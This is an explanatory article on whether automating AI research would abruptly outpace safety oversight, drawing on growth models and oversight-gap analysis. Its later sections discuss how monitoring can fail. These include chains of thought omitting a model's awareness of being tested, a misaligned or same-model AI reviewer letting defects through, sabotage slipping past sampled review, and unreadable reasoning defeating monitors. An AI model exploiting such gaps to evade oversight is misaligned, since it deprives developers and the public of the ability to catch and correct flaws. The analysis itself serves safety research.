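# Whether AI systems that automate AI research would cause a discontinuity in safety oversight

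## Research automation, oversight and what counts as a discontinuity

AI research automation, often called "AI R&D automation" by companies and in policy papers, is the use of AI systems to carry out parts of the research and engineering that improve AI systems. The practice has spread quickly. By May 2026, AI systems produced over 80% of approved code at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, according to company figures cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The systems still make mistakes that people have to correct. Researchers dispute how danger grows as the need for people shrinks. It might rise roughly in step with automation, or abruptly near the end, when AI systems run most of a research programme and few people can follow what they do.

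The idea goes back to the early years of computing. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*, Turing (1951) questioned the commonplace that nobody can make a machine to think for them. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. But he wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition quoted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* Chan,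 Winter and colleagues use Good's phrase "intelligence explosion" for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

### One project, with more and more of it automated

In an invented example, a team at an AI company suspects that its next model would do better at mathematics if the company removed near-duplicate documents from the training data. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides work of this kind into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. The team first has to pick this idea over dozens of others, because it has limited computing power for experiments. It then writes a program that finds duplicates, builds one dataset with them and one without, and chooses a mathematics test. It trains a small model on each dataset, spreading the job over many machines and watching for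 crashes. When the scores come in, it has to rule out mundane explanations for any difference, such as test questions that leaked into one of the datasets.

Someone senior then decides whether to use the filter in the next large training run. Such runs can take three months or more, so a mistake here is far more serious than one in the small experiment. Chan, Padarath and colleagues class launching a training run as a high-stakes decision, along with dividing computing power among teams and releasing a model.

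When AI is used as an assistant, a person still works on every part of the research. For example, a researcher might ask for a function that compares two documents, then read the code and correct it. Because she built the experiment, she understands it.

As a supervised worker, the AI system gets a paragraph of instructions. It writes the filter, builds the datasets, starts the training, restarts it when a machine fails and returns two pages of charts. The researcher spends more of her time checking that the experiment was sound, and she has more to check. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop where an employee of a leading AI company described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand training environments, far more than he could have made himself. Nobody reads each of a thousand environments as closely as they would read a single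 one. In the invented project, the researcher can now notice a bug in the duplicate finder only if it visibly affects the charts or if she opens the code.

As a manager, the AI system proposes two hundred ideas, ranks them, divides the computing power, assigns each experiment to other AI systems and recommends ten changes for the next training run. The duplicate filter is the seventh of these changes, and the people in charge see only a memo. Parts of this are already within reach. Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, and in some cases beat human experts.

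People may keep signing off on decisions for a long time, but AI involvement in a decision comes in degrees. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose asking company staff whether an AI system supplied the options that people chose from, provided the analysis or drafted the memo, and whether people adopted its recommendation without significant changes. A person could still sign off if the answer to every question were yes, so a rule that "a person approves every training run" reveals little about who decides.

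Full automation means that no step needs human work, though people may still supervise. Authors use a related term, recursive self-improvement, in different senses. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves it for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that "we are not there yet". Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies it even where people do almost all of the work, and in that sense it has already begun.

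### Oversight and the oversight gap

Chan, Padarath and colleagues define an actor's oversight of AI research as the extent to which the actor understands the process and exercises informed control over it to get the outputs they want. Oversight is therefore limited when an executive signs off on research without understanding it, or when an auditor reads every log but cannot stop a training run.

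The oversight gap is the difference between how much oversight the AI research process needs (oversight demand) and how much it gets. Oversight capacity is the expertise, staff time and monitoring tools that a company could use for oversight if it chose to.

A pharmacy illustrates the difference between the demand for checks, the capacity to do them, and the gap between checks needed and checks done. One pharmacist checks a hundred prescriptions a day, all of which need checking, so the gap is zero. The owner then installs a dispensing machine that fills four hundred. The pharmacist can properly check a hundred and fifty, so if every prescription still needs a check, the gap is two hundred and fifty. The owner hires a second pharmacist, doubling capacity, but assigns her to the sales counter, so the gap stays the same. Suppose instead that the machine proves so reliable on routine prescriptions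 that only one in four needs a pharmacist's check. Demand falls to a hundred and the gap closes, even though the pharmacist checks a smaller share of prescriptions than before.

AI research has no such simple count. People disagree about how much speed or money a company should give up for an extra check, so Chan, Padarath and colleagues analyse changes in oversight demand rather than its absolute level.

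Automating AI research can make oversight easier or harder. It can give researchers more time for review, although a company may use that time to make models more capable. AI systems leave extensive logs of their work, and a company can monitor them continuously, which human staff would not accept. But automated researchers produce more work per hour that needs review, and their results may rest on mathematics that nobody on the team knows. People who stop writing code also lose the detailed knowledge that lets them spot errors in it.

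Chan, Padarath and colleagues support the hopeful case with an analogy to programming languages. Programmers once wrote instructions close to the machine's own code; today they write in higher-level languages, which other software translates. As a result, they build more complex programs that still behave roughly as intended. The analogy fits an AI acting as a supervised worker fairly well, but it fits one acting as a manager badly, because translation software does not choose which program to write.

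### What could change abruptly, and in what way

Claims about a sudden rise in danger tend to conflate the pace of progress (how much more capable AI systems become each month), the oversight gap, and the harm an undetected failure could do. Any one of these can increase suddenly without the others changing.

A company might double its pace and automate its monitoring at the same time, keeping the gap constant. If it instead stopped requiring human review of AI-written code, the gap would jump even though no model had improved. Or it might keep its models and checks the same but give one AI system permission to edit the next model's training data. An error that slipped through would then pass into the next model, where previously it would only have spoiled an experiment. The Decoder reports that Anthropic fears a version of this, in which rare cases of misalignment, where an AI system pursues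 goals its developers did not intend, could compound under full recursive self-improvement until people lose control.

The quantities do influence one another. If progress speeds up, each decision to train a new model may bring a much larger leap in capability than it does today, and so carry more risk. Ord adds that larger jumps between releases would deprive society of the chance to learn from the harms caused by moderately powerful systems. Chan, Padarath and colleagues include the stakes of a decision in oversight demand. It also helps to track potential harm separately, because a reviewer who misses one error in fifty may be adequate one year and dangerous the next if each error can do more harm.

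"Abruptly" needs the same care. The table follows an invented capability score through one year, in three versions.

| Shape of the rise | January | April | July | October | January |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden step | 10 | 13 | 154 | 157 | 160 |
| Change of slope | 10 | 13 | 62 | 111 | 160 |
| Steep smooth rise | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |

In the top row, the score jumps once and then goes back to gaining three points a quarter. In the middle row, it gains three points, then forty-nine every quarter from April onwards. Both count as discontinuities, the first in the score itself and the second in its growth rate. The bottom row has no discontinuity because the score doubles every quarter throughout.

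A steep, smooth rise may be as dangerous as a step, but it gives warning to people who are measuring it, which matters if they have to prepare. Someone who measured the bottom row carefully from January to July could have predicted the following January's value, but nobody could have done that for the other rows from their first two entries.

Measured AI capability rises in steps because it arrives in successive models. Ord compares this to audio feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are thirty metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, which listeners often do not notice. The steps in AI development can last months or years. A new model that beats the old one is therefore not evidence of a discontinuity unless the improvement is large compared with earlier ones.

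Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made a large jump on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The blog analysis *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* asked whether this was a one-off boost or the start of a faster trend. One model's result is not enough to tell. In the table, the top and middle rows both turn upwards after April and differ only in their later entries.

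### How a smooth rise looks from outside

In the bottom row, capability doubles every three months. An engineer inside the company who checks the score every week sees it grow by about 5% each time, which is quick, but no week stands out. An official who gets one report a year sees a sixteenfold increase. If capability had doubled only once a year, the annual report would have shown a twofold increase, and the official might reasonably have thought the reporting schedule good enough. At the faster rate, the same schedule makes smooth growth look like a sudden jump.

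Infrequent reports also hide real breaks. The official's two readings are 10 and 160, and they fit all three rows equally well.

Secrecy adds to the effect because companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them, a practice known as internal deployment. Outsiders therefore learn of a capability only after it has begun to speed up work on the next model. Toner and colleagues expect that faster research could widen the gap between the best public systems and the best internal ones. They describe a scenario in which research accelerates enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start to operate outside the company and "their impact is suddenly very large".

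Companies' choice of what to automate first may be a second reason why a gradual change inside a laboratory could look sudden elsewhere. The forum post *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* argues that the leading developers are all trying to automate AI research and have little reason to automate other jobs yet, except to raise or earn money. They would then get gains in research as soon as those became available, while other occupations might see little until the developers turned to them. The post argues from incentives and offers no measurements, and the amount these companies already earn from selling AI for other work counts somewhat against it.

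The sudden jump that outsiders see is also real. A legislature or a hospital has to respond to what reaches it, and if sixteen times as much arrives at once, it isn't helped by somebody else having watched the increase week by week.

### The two claims

Participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible. They disagreed widely about how likely it is, and those with strong views tended to expect either rapid progress to a high degree of automation or slower progress that levels off much earlier. One could also expect a discontinuity in one quantity but not in another. For example, AI progress could stay steady while oversight collapses when companies stop reading what their AI systems produce.

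The sharp-rise claim is that once AI systems do nearly all of the research, each improved system could speed up work on the next while people lose the knowledge and time to check it. Within months, the danger would exceed what existing safeguards can handle. The gradual-growth claim is that automation extends earlier software tools task by task, and that scarce computing power, slow experiments and tasks that are hard to automate limit its pace. If so, people can strengthen their checks as they learn where AI systems fail.

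## Growth models of research that speeds itself up

The feedback loop behind the sharp-rise claim might run on better software, without any new chips. Each improvement enlarges the automated workforce, but researchers find the easy ideas first, so each further improvement takes more work. Economists developed equations for these two opposing effects to explain growth in ordinary industries, and much of the recent work on an intelligence explosion adapts them.

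"Software" here means everything except chips, including algorithms, training data, code and the way a company organises its research. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask what would happen if AI systems could do all AI research while the stock of chips stayed fixed. Chan, Winter and colleagues also focus on software, because a company can put an improved AI system back to work almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

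### The growth equation

Chan, Winter and colleagues write A for the quality of AI software and E for the effective amount of research labour. Quality then improves at the speed

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour speeds up research. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress; if λ is 0.5, it raises the rate by only about 40%. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, a team that improves its software by 10% a year will manage only 5% a year once the software is twice as good.

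As long as people do the research, E grows only when companies hire. Under full automation, software does the research. Software that runs twice as efficiently lets a company run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips, so E is proportional to A. Substituting this into the equation gives dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β), where c is a constant. Dividing by A gives a percentage growth rate of c × A^(λ−β). This rate rises as software improves if the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, are above 1, and falls if they are below 1.

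Chan, Winter and colleagues work through a case with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to double training efficiency. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

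The table compares this case with two others that have the same first doubling. The bottom row uses invented values, λ = 0.8 and β = 1.

| Months per doubling | 1st | 3rd | 5th | 7th | 9th | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1.39 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 17 |
| r = 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 40.5 |
| r = 0.8 | 4.5 | 5.9 | 7.8 | 10.3 | 13.6 | 75 |

With r at 0.8, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the one before. The software still becomes 512 times better without any human work, but this takes more than six years, and by the end progress has slowed to less than a third of its starting pace.

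An r just above 1 would not produce much of an explosion either. With λ = 1.1 and β = 1, progress would take about five years to become ten times as fast, and the software would have to be ten billion times better by then. Chan, Winter and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches computational and physical limits. A loop this weak could easily reach those limits before progress became ten times as fast.

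The 17-month figure also depends on λ, not just r. In the standard version of the model, which Ord sets out, λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. A λ of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed. If λ is 1 and β is lowered to keep r at 1.39, research reaches the tenfold pace after about 23 months.

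The case covers only software. The simulation in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that half of recent AI progress came from software and half from greater computing power. On that split, if computing power kept growing as before, software progress ten times as fast would make overall AI progress about five and a half times as fast.

### Estimating r

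Researchers estimate r from historical data. When software quality (A) grows at a steady rate, E^λ must grow as fast as A^β, so r equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort (E). If software quality doubled every year while the number of researchers doubled every two years, r would be 2.

Eth and Davidson compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown in several areas of computing. In image recognition, for example, OpenAI found that leading algorithms in 2017 needed an eighteenth as much computing power to run as those in 2012 for the same results, which means efficiency doubled about every 15 months. Eth and Davidson conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which puts r above 1.

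The values of λ and β in the 17-month case are averages from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Their central estimates of r for three subfields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% credible intervals, which should each contain the true value with 90% probability, are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three intervals include values below 1, at which fully automated research would slow down.

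These intervals do not cover every source of error. Ho and Whitfill measure research labour by counting a field's published researchers, which misleads if researchers in neighbouring fields also contributed and their numbers grew at a different rate. Computing power also grew quickly throughout the period, and some algorithms, including the transformer design behind today's language models, bring large gains only with a great deal of computing power for training. Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that the historical estimates may credit software with gains that needed more chips, which would make r too high for a world where the stock of chips is fixed.

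Other omissions make the estimate lower. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training. They also treat a more capable AI researcher as equivalent to several ordinary ones, although an exceptional researcher may do work that no number of mediocre ones could. The central estimates suggest acceleration, but the data are too weak to support a timetable.

### A workforce of millions

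The 17-month case starts at today's pace, so it leaves out any immediate jump in speed when AI systems take over the research. Eth and Davidson expect a large jump. They argue that a company able to fully automate its research could soon run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers, and that progress would be much faster even before the feedback loop sped it up further.

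Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate the size of an automated research workforce from tokens, the fragments of text that language models produce. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens a day. In tests on AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing ten trillion by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction, the estimate ranges from 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of researchers that leading companies employ.

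This estimate assumes that expert-level AI systems will cost about as much to run as today's systems. It also counts everything OpenAI's chips could generate, but a company that kept serving customers would have less to spare.

A workforce thousands of times larger would not make research thousands of times faster. Economists have checked these growth models against industries that grow by a few percent a year, and nobody knows whether the models hold for an increase in labour that large. Some problems also have to be solved in order, which is the basis for Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*.

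### Why the last tasks matter

If AI systems do a share f of a research project s times faster than people can, the whole project runs 1/(1−f+f/s) times faster. Suppose a project would take people 100 days, and AI systems do 90% of the work 30 times faster. People still need ten days for their part and the AI systems need three, so the project takes 13 days, and it would take at least ten however fast the AI systems became.

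The formula assumes that the remaining human steps take as long as before, which implies that staff whose work has been automated cannot speed them up. If 100 people were spread across the steps in proportion to the time each step takes, 90% automation would leave ten with their old work and free the other ninety. If all ninety could help with the remaining steps, and the work divided perfectly, the ten days of human work would shrink to one and the project would take four days.

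| Share of the work automated (f) | 50% | 90% | 99% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up if freed staff cannot help | 1.9 | 7.7 | 23 | 30 |
| Speed-up if they can, and the work divides perfectly | 3.8 | 25 | 30 | 30 |

If staff freed by automation cannot help with the remaining tasks, automating the last tenth of the work raises the speed-up from 7.7 to 30. If they can help, the project already runs 25 times faster when 90% of the work is automated, and the last tenth adds little. A late surge therefore happens only if extra people cannot speed up the remaining tasks. Deciding which line of research should get next year's computing power is probably such a task, but checking a large batch of experimental results is not, because ninety newcomers could easily divide the work.

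Economic models usually let people move between tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) allocates labour and computing power among research tasks to produce the most research. As technology improves, the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by a constant proportion, so it becomes tiny but never reaches zero. As a result, no final task holds back all the others until it is automated.

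Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add research on hardware and the wider economy. In their model, advances in one research sector help the others, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In one simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead within six years to a singularity, the point at which the model's output becomes infinite. They find that tasks that are hard to automate do not overturn the result if automation advances fast enough. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about whether it will, and Chan, Winter and colleagues say that data are lacking on which tasks will be hard to automate.

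Including hardware in the feedback loop makes acceleration more likely but slower to arrive. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50%, compared with about 65% for a loop through better chip technology and 80% for one through chip production. These figures are the writers' own judgements.

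Automation may also produce a burst of progress that soon runs out. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) considers a system that needs two processes, only one of which AI can improve. If each uses half the computing power, making one of them a hundred times more efficient cuts the total by just under half. The paper calls this kind of short burst a "growth spurt". Such spurts are likely where results are easy to check, as when engineers tune code to run faster on existing chips.

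### Computing power for experiments

Automated researchers still have to test their ideas, and every test uses chips. More thinking might make up for fewer experiments, because good researchers choose better ideas and learn more from small trials. But ideas may need testing at close to full scale, in which case a million extra researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examined spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 for evidence of whether computing power and researchers can replace each other. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in those years. If the companies responded by buying far more computing power per employee, that would suggest substitution is possible. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. A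 value above 1 means the two inputs can largely replace each other, while a value below 1 means a shortage of either limits total research output.

Their first specification compares labour with raw computing power and gives an elasticity of 2.58, meaning that when pay rose by 1% relative to the price of computing, companies used about 2.6% more computing power per employee. With that elasticity, the condition for an explosion is the one derived above, λ greater than β.

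The second specification replaces raw computing power with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. These experiments required more computing power as models grew, and the estimated elasticity is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. More efficient algorithms would not by themselves allow more of these experiments, because they reduce the computing power each experiment needs and increase the size of the largest models in equal proportion. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, since even a fixed team of human researchers could then cause an explosion.

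Both results come from the same 27 observations, and the data are rough. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they set it at a third of training computing for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90% of research and development computing and final training runs only 10%. Using the wrong ratio would do little harm if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over the years, it could distort both results, especially the second, because that specification uses the ratio to measure experiments.

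Even if the need to run experiments eventually limits research, progress may speed up a lot first. Davidson's forum post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* works through a case where labour and computing power are mild complements, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.83. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then make software progress at most about 30 times faster. The existing data are consistent with a ceiling of 30, no speed-up at all, or no ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. More cheaply, they could ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff or twice the chips.

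### Long training runs

When r is 1.39, the time per doubling shrinks so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into about 19 months. Ord explains that this cannot happen if the time each trip around the loop takes, which he calls the generation time, never falls below some fixed length. Only a finite number of generations then fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite improvement. Capability can still grow faster than exponentially, but it cannot become infinite by a particular date.

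The minimum training time also limits progress long before growth would become infinite. Suppose every generation of AI needs a three-month training run and doubles software quality once. The first doubling then takes 4.5 months, the second 3.4 months, and each later one three months, so progress never exceeds one and a half times its starting speed. For progress to become ten times as fast with three-month runs, each generation would have to be about a hundred times better than its predecessor. Researchers would have to design it from small experiments, without having trained anything in between. Long training runs therefore limit progress more if small experiments are a poor guide to large models.

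Eth and Davidson think that more efficient algorithms could shorten training runs. A company can also keep improving a model after its main training run without starting again. Some of these loops of improvement are very fast, because AI systems can redesign the software tools around a model in seconds. Ord doubts that the fast loops could go far if the underlying model stayed the same.

Ord considers it plausible that an explosion would pass through several phases. Growth starts at the pace of human research and speeds up as automation shortens the generation time. Once that time can fall no further, growth continues at a steady, much faster percentage rate, then levels off as the software nears its limits. Ord does not find this reassuring, because even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

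### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out how strong the loop is today. They test for self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour or computing power. This is a weaker condition than an "intelligence explosion", a term they reserve for capability that becomes infinite in finite time. Acceleration is self-sustaining if the product of three quantities is greater than 1: the return to research, the effect of better AI on research effort, and the effect of better algorithms on AI capability.

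One estimate sets the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. It measures capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where the effect of better algorithms is about 6.5. The product of these two values and the proportional gain in research productivity per index point exceeds 1 if that gain is more than about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early estimates of the benefit to engineers were not clearly above zero. More recently, Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, below the 15% threshold, which would require about a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues also consider the self-reported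 fourfold figure very likely too high, and a gain on the tasks people do is usually larger than the gain in research as a whole. They conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration is not under way.

The threshold is also uncertain because it depends on the return to research. It would be 11% per index point if the return were 1.39, as in the case that Chan, Winter and colleagues work through, and 19% if the return were 0.8. The comparison is rough, because Cunningham and colleagues count computing power as a research input, while the 1.39 is based on people alone. Cunningham and colleagues also believe that the effect of each index point is growing, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. An average over more than a year could hide a recent rise. One measurement could not settle the matter anyway, since the loop may strengthen or weaken at capability levels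 that nobody has reached. Ord regards such measurements as limited evidence and recommends tracking how they change, along with the generation time.

### Which shape the models produce

Capability grows smoothly in all of these equations, and Eth and Davidson state that their analysis does not depend on discontinuous jumps. When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, so growth is steeper than it would be with a constant doubling time. When r is below 1, growth slows down.

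Any discontinuity has to come from how companies automate, which is outside the growth equation. If one new model took a company from 90% to full automation, and staff freed by the earlier automation could not have helped with the remaining work, the pace of research would rise almost fourfold at once, changing the slope of progress. If the company instead automated the same work task by task and moved staff to the remaining tasks as it went, the increase would be spread over the whole transition. On either path, measured capability would rise in steps, one for each new model.

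## The argument that oversight fails sharply as automation nears completion

People could lose track of AI research even if it never sped up. A company with enough chips could run so many copies of a single, unchanging model that its staff could no longer read their work. The case for a sharp failure of oversight therefore rests only partly on the growth models. It has six premises:

1. AI systems produce more work than people can review.
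2. People who stop doing the research lose the skill to judge it.
3. Companies hand the checking to other AI systems, which may share the faults of the systems that did the work.
4. An undetected flaw can pass into the next model, which then helps to build the one after it.
5. As companies need fewer researchers, decisions concentrate in a few hands.
6. Governments and the public learn about internal systems late.

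If all six hold, a company close to full automation would depend on work that few of its staff understand, and outsiders would have little chance of noticing a serious flaw before it spread.

The volume of work can grow, people's skills can fade, systems can share faults and decisions can become concentrated at today's pace of progress. Models can inherit flaws and outsiders can learn of developments late at any pace, but fast progress makes both much more harmful. If a company takes six months to notice a flaw, the flaw reaches at most one successor when the company trains a new model every year, but about six when it trains one every month.

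The preprint *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) gives three reasons to expect a failure that people could not reverse. It argues that automated researchers will write too much for people to read, that better AI will speed up the research that improves it, and that automation will help capabilities research more than alignment research because capabilities are easier to test. Only the second reason depends on accelerating progress. Lermen's simple model of that acceleration assumes that research overcomes its bottlenecks. The model gives a constant percentage growth rate, so progress in it rises steeply but without a discontinuity.

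### When output passes the limit of review

A hypothetical company has 1,000 staff who each spend a fifth of the day reading AI output, such as code changes and experiment reports. Together they can read 20,000 contributions a day. The AI systems produce 5,000 a day at first, and their output doubles every four months.

| Month | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions a day | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 | 160,000 |
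| Share that staff can read | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |

Output grows smoothly throughout, but the share that staff can read stays at 100% until month 8 and then halves every four months. The slope changes because output passes the fixed amount that staff can read. Slower growth would only postpone this change. If output doubled once a year, staff would fall behind after two years.

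A manager who tracks how much of the staff's reading capacity is in use can see it rise from a quarter to a half by month 4 and work out when staff will have none left. Tracking only the share of work that staff read gives no warning of this.

Staff freed by automation could supervise instead. If all 1,000 people reviewed full time, they could read 100,000 contributions a day, which would move the limit from month 8 to about month 17. But the company can make this change only once, and after that, doubling the number of reviewers would add only four months.

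Making AI systems more reliable could help more, because their reliability can keep improving as output grows. Suppose one contribution in a hundred has a serious defect, and staff catch every defect in the work they read. At month 20, 1,400 defects a day would go undetected. If the defect rate instead halved every four months, the AI systems would produce a constant 50 defects a day, and only about 44 would go undetected at month 20. Whether volume alone overwhelms oversight therefore depends on how fast AI systems become more reliable compared with how fast their output grows.

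Staff can also learn a lot from a sample. At month 20, a random sample of 20,000 contributions would contain about 200 defects at the original rate, enough to estimate that rate to within about 15%. Staff would easily spot a general decline in quality, but there is a seven in eight chance that a single sabotaged training script would not be in the sample. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes random checks on whether staff understand the work, and these too are better at finding widespread failures than rare ones.

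Lermen estimates a much larger mismatch than the invented company faces. He assumes 10,000 AI agents that each produce 1,000 tokens a second, or about a trillion tokens a day altogether. A thousand people reading full time could read about 100 million words a day, roughly one ten-thousandth as much. If the number of agents grows in line with the world's computing power, the ratio of AI output to human reading would reach about a million in four years.

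His count includes every intermediate step of the agents' reasoning, and nobody reviews a human colleague's reasoning in that much detail. In the tests that Chan, Winter and colleagues used to estimate the size of an automated workforce, a day's research took about 500,000 tokens. At that rate, a trillion tokens would amount to two million days of research. If each day's work came with a 500-word summary, the summaries would contain a billion words, only ten times what the thousand people could read. However, AI systems would write the summaries, so staff would depend on those systems to report what went wrong.

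Both calculations concern the amount of work, and the work could still be easy to follow. Bodkin and colleagues expect the amount of research to overwhelm human reviewers long before AI produces research that experts cannot understand.

### AI reviewers and shared faults

The hypothetical company now adds an AI reviewer that reads every contribution and, in tests, catches 95% of defects. How much this helps depends on which defects it misses.

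| Defects that escape each day | Month 8 | Month 12 | Month 16 | Month 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff alone | 0 | 200 | 600 | 1,400 |
| With an AI reviewer, independent misses | 0 | 10 | 30 | 70 |
| With an AI reviewer, half of the defects invisible to author and reviewer | 0 | 105 | 315 | 735 |

In the middle row, the reviewer is equally likely to miss any defect, whatever mistake the author made. A second reviewer whose misses were independent of the first's would cut the month 20 figure from 70 to about 4.

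In the bottom row, the author and the reviewer are copies of the same model. The author removes the defects it recognises before submitting its work, so many of those that remain are ones that neither it nor its copy can recognise. If these make up half of the remaining defects, 735 defects a day escape review at month 20, and a second reviewing copy reduces this only to about 700. If they make up all of them, the AI reviewer catches nothing. The company might not find this out from its tests, because a reviewer can catch 95% of the errors that people planted and still miss the errors its own model tends to make.

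Another copy of the model would help less than a model with different training or a check that does not rely on a model's judgement, such as running the code. In all three rows, defects start to escape after month 8, when staff can no longer read everything. AI review determines how steeply the number of escaped defects then rises, so shared faults make the rise steeper but do not create a threshold of their own.

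An AI reviewer might also let defects through because it is misaligned. Lermen points out that automated oversight needs an aligned overseer, and building one is an unsolved problem. Researchers are developing ways to contain untrusted AI systems, which could limit the damage. Bodkin and colleagues accept that AI-written critiques can help human reviewers but do not think AI review can replace human understanding.

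Supporters of automated checking reply that monitoring can grow along with the research because software can read the logs AI systems leave. Chan, Padarath and colleagues say these logs include chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works) and traces of a model's internal activity.

The written reasoning can omit important things, though. In tests of Claude Mythos Preview that Lermen cites, about 1% of transcripts included the model mentioning that it was being tested, while probes of its internal activity detected this awareness in 29%. This is evidence against relying on the written reasoning, but it also shows that a company with access to a model's internals can find what the text leaves out.

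Lermen adds that an automated researcher might adopt a more efficient design whose reasoning people cannot read at all. Monitoring that depended on readable reasoning would fail as soon as the company switched to that design.

Monitoring also needs people to respond to its warnings, and more alerts can make them pay less attention to each one. In *Where does the race to automate AI research end?*, a talk on the preprint, Lermen argues that people who have seen five false alarms are likely to press "OK" at the sixth.

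### Whether safety research can keep up

AI could also speed up the research that makes oversight possible. Lermen himself cites an Anthropic project in which AI agents propose and test ideas for supervising a stronger model with a weaker one. One listener at his talk suggested that people haven't solved some alignment problems because the mathematics is so hard, and that better AI might suddenly make them tractable. Another suggested that automation might help alignment more than it helps capabilities research, because alignment has far fewer researchers.

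Lermen considers this possible but unlikely. Researchers disagree about what alignment means, which makes it hard to score an automated researcher's results. He also expects companies to give most of their computing power to capabilities research, since a company that reserved half for safety would probably fall behind.

The measurement problem affects some kinds of safety research more than others. A tool that finds planted bugs is as easy to score as one that writes code, so automated checking of code could improve about as fast as automated coding. Research on whether a model is honest when it suspects it is being tested is much harder to score. Companies or regulators could also change the split of computing power. If safety research does fall behind, the oversight gap widens gradually, unless companies switch to automated research all at once.

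### Losing the skill to judge

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating a system can make it harder to oversee, partly because the people who watch it lose their skills. Bodkin and colleagues apply this to AI research, where a researcher who has not debugged a training run for two years may have to decide whether a strange result is a discovery or a bug.

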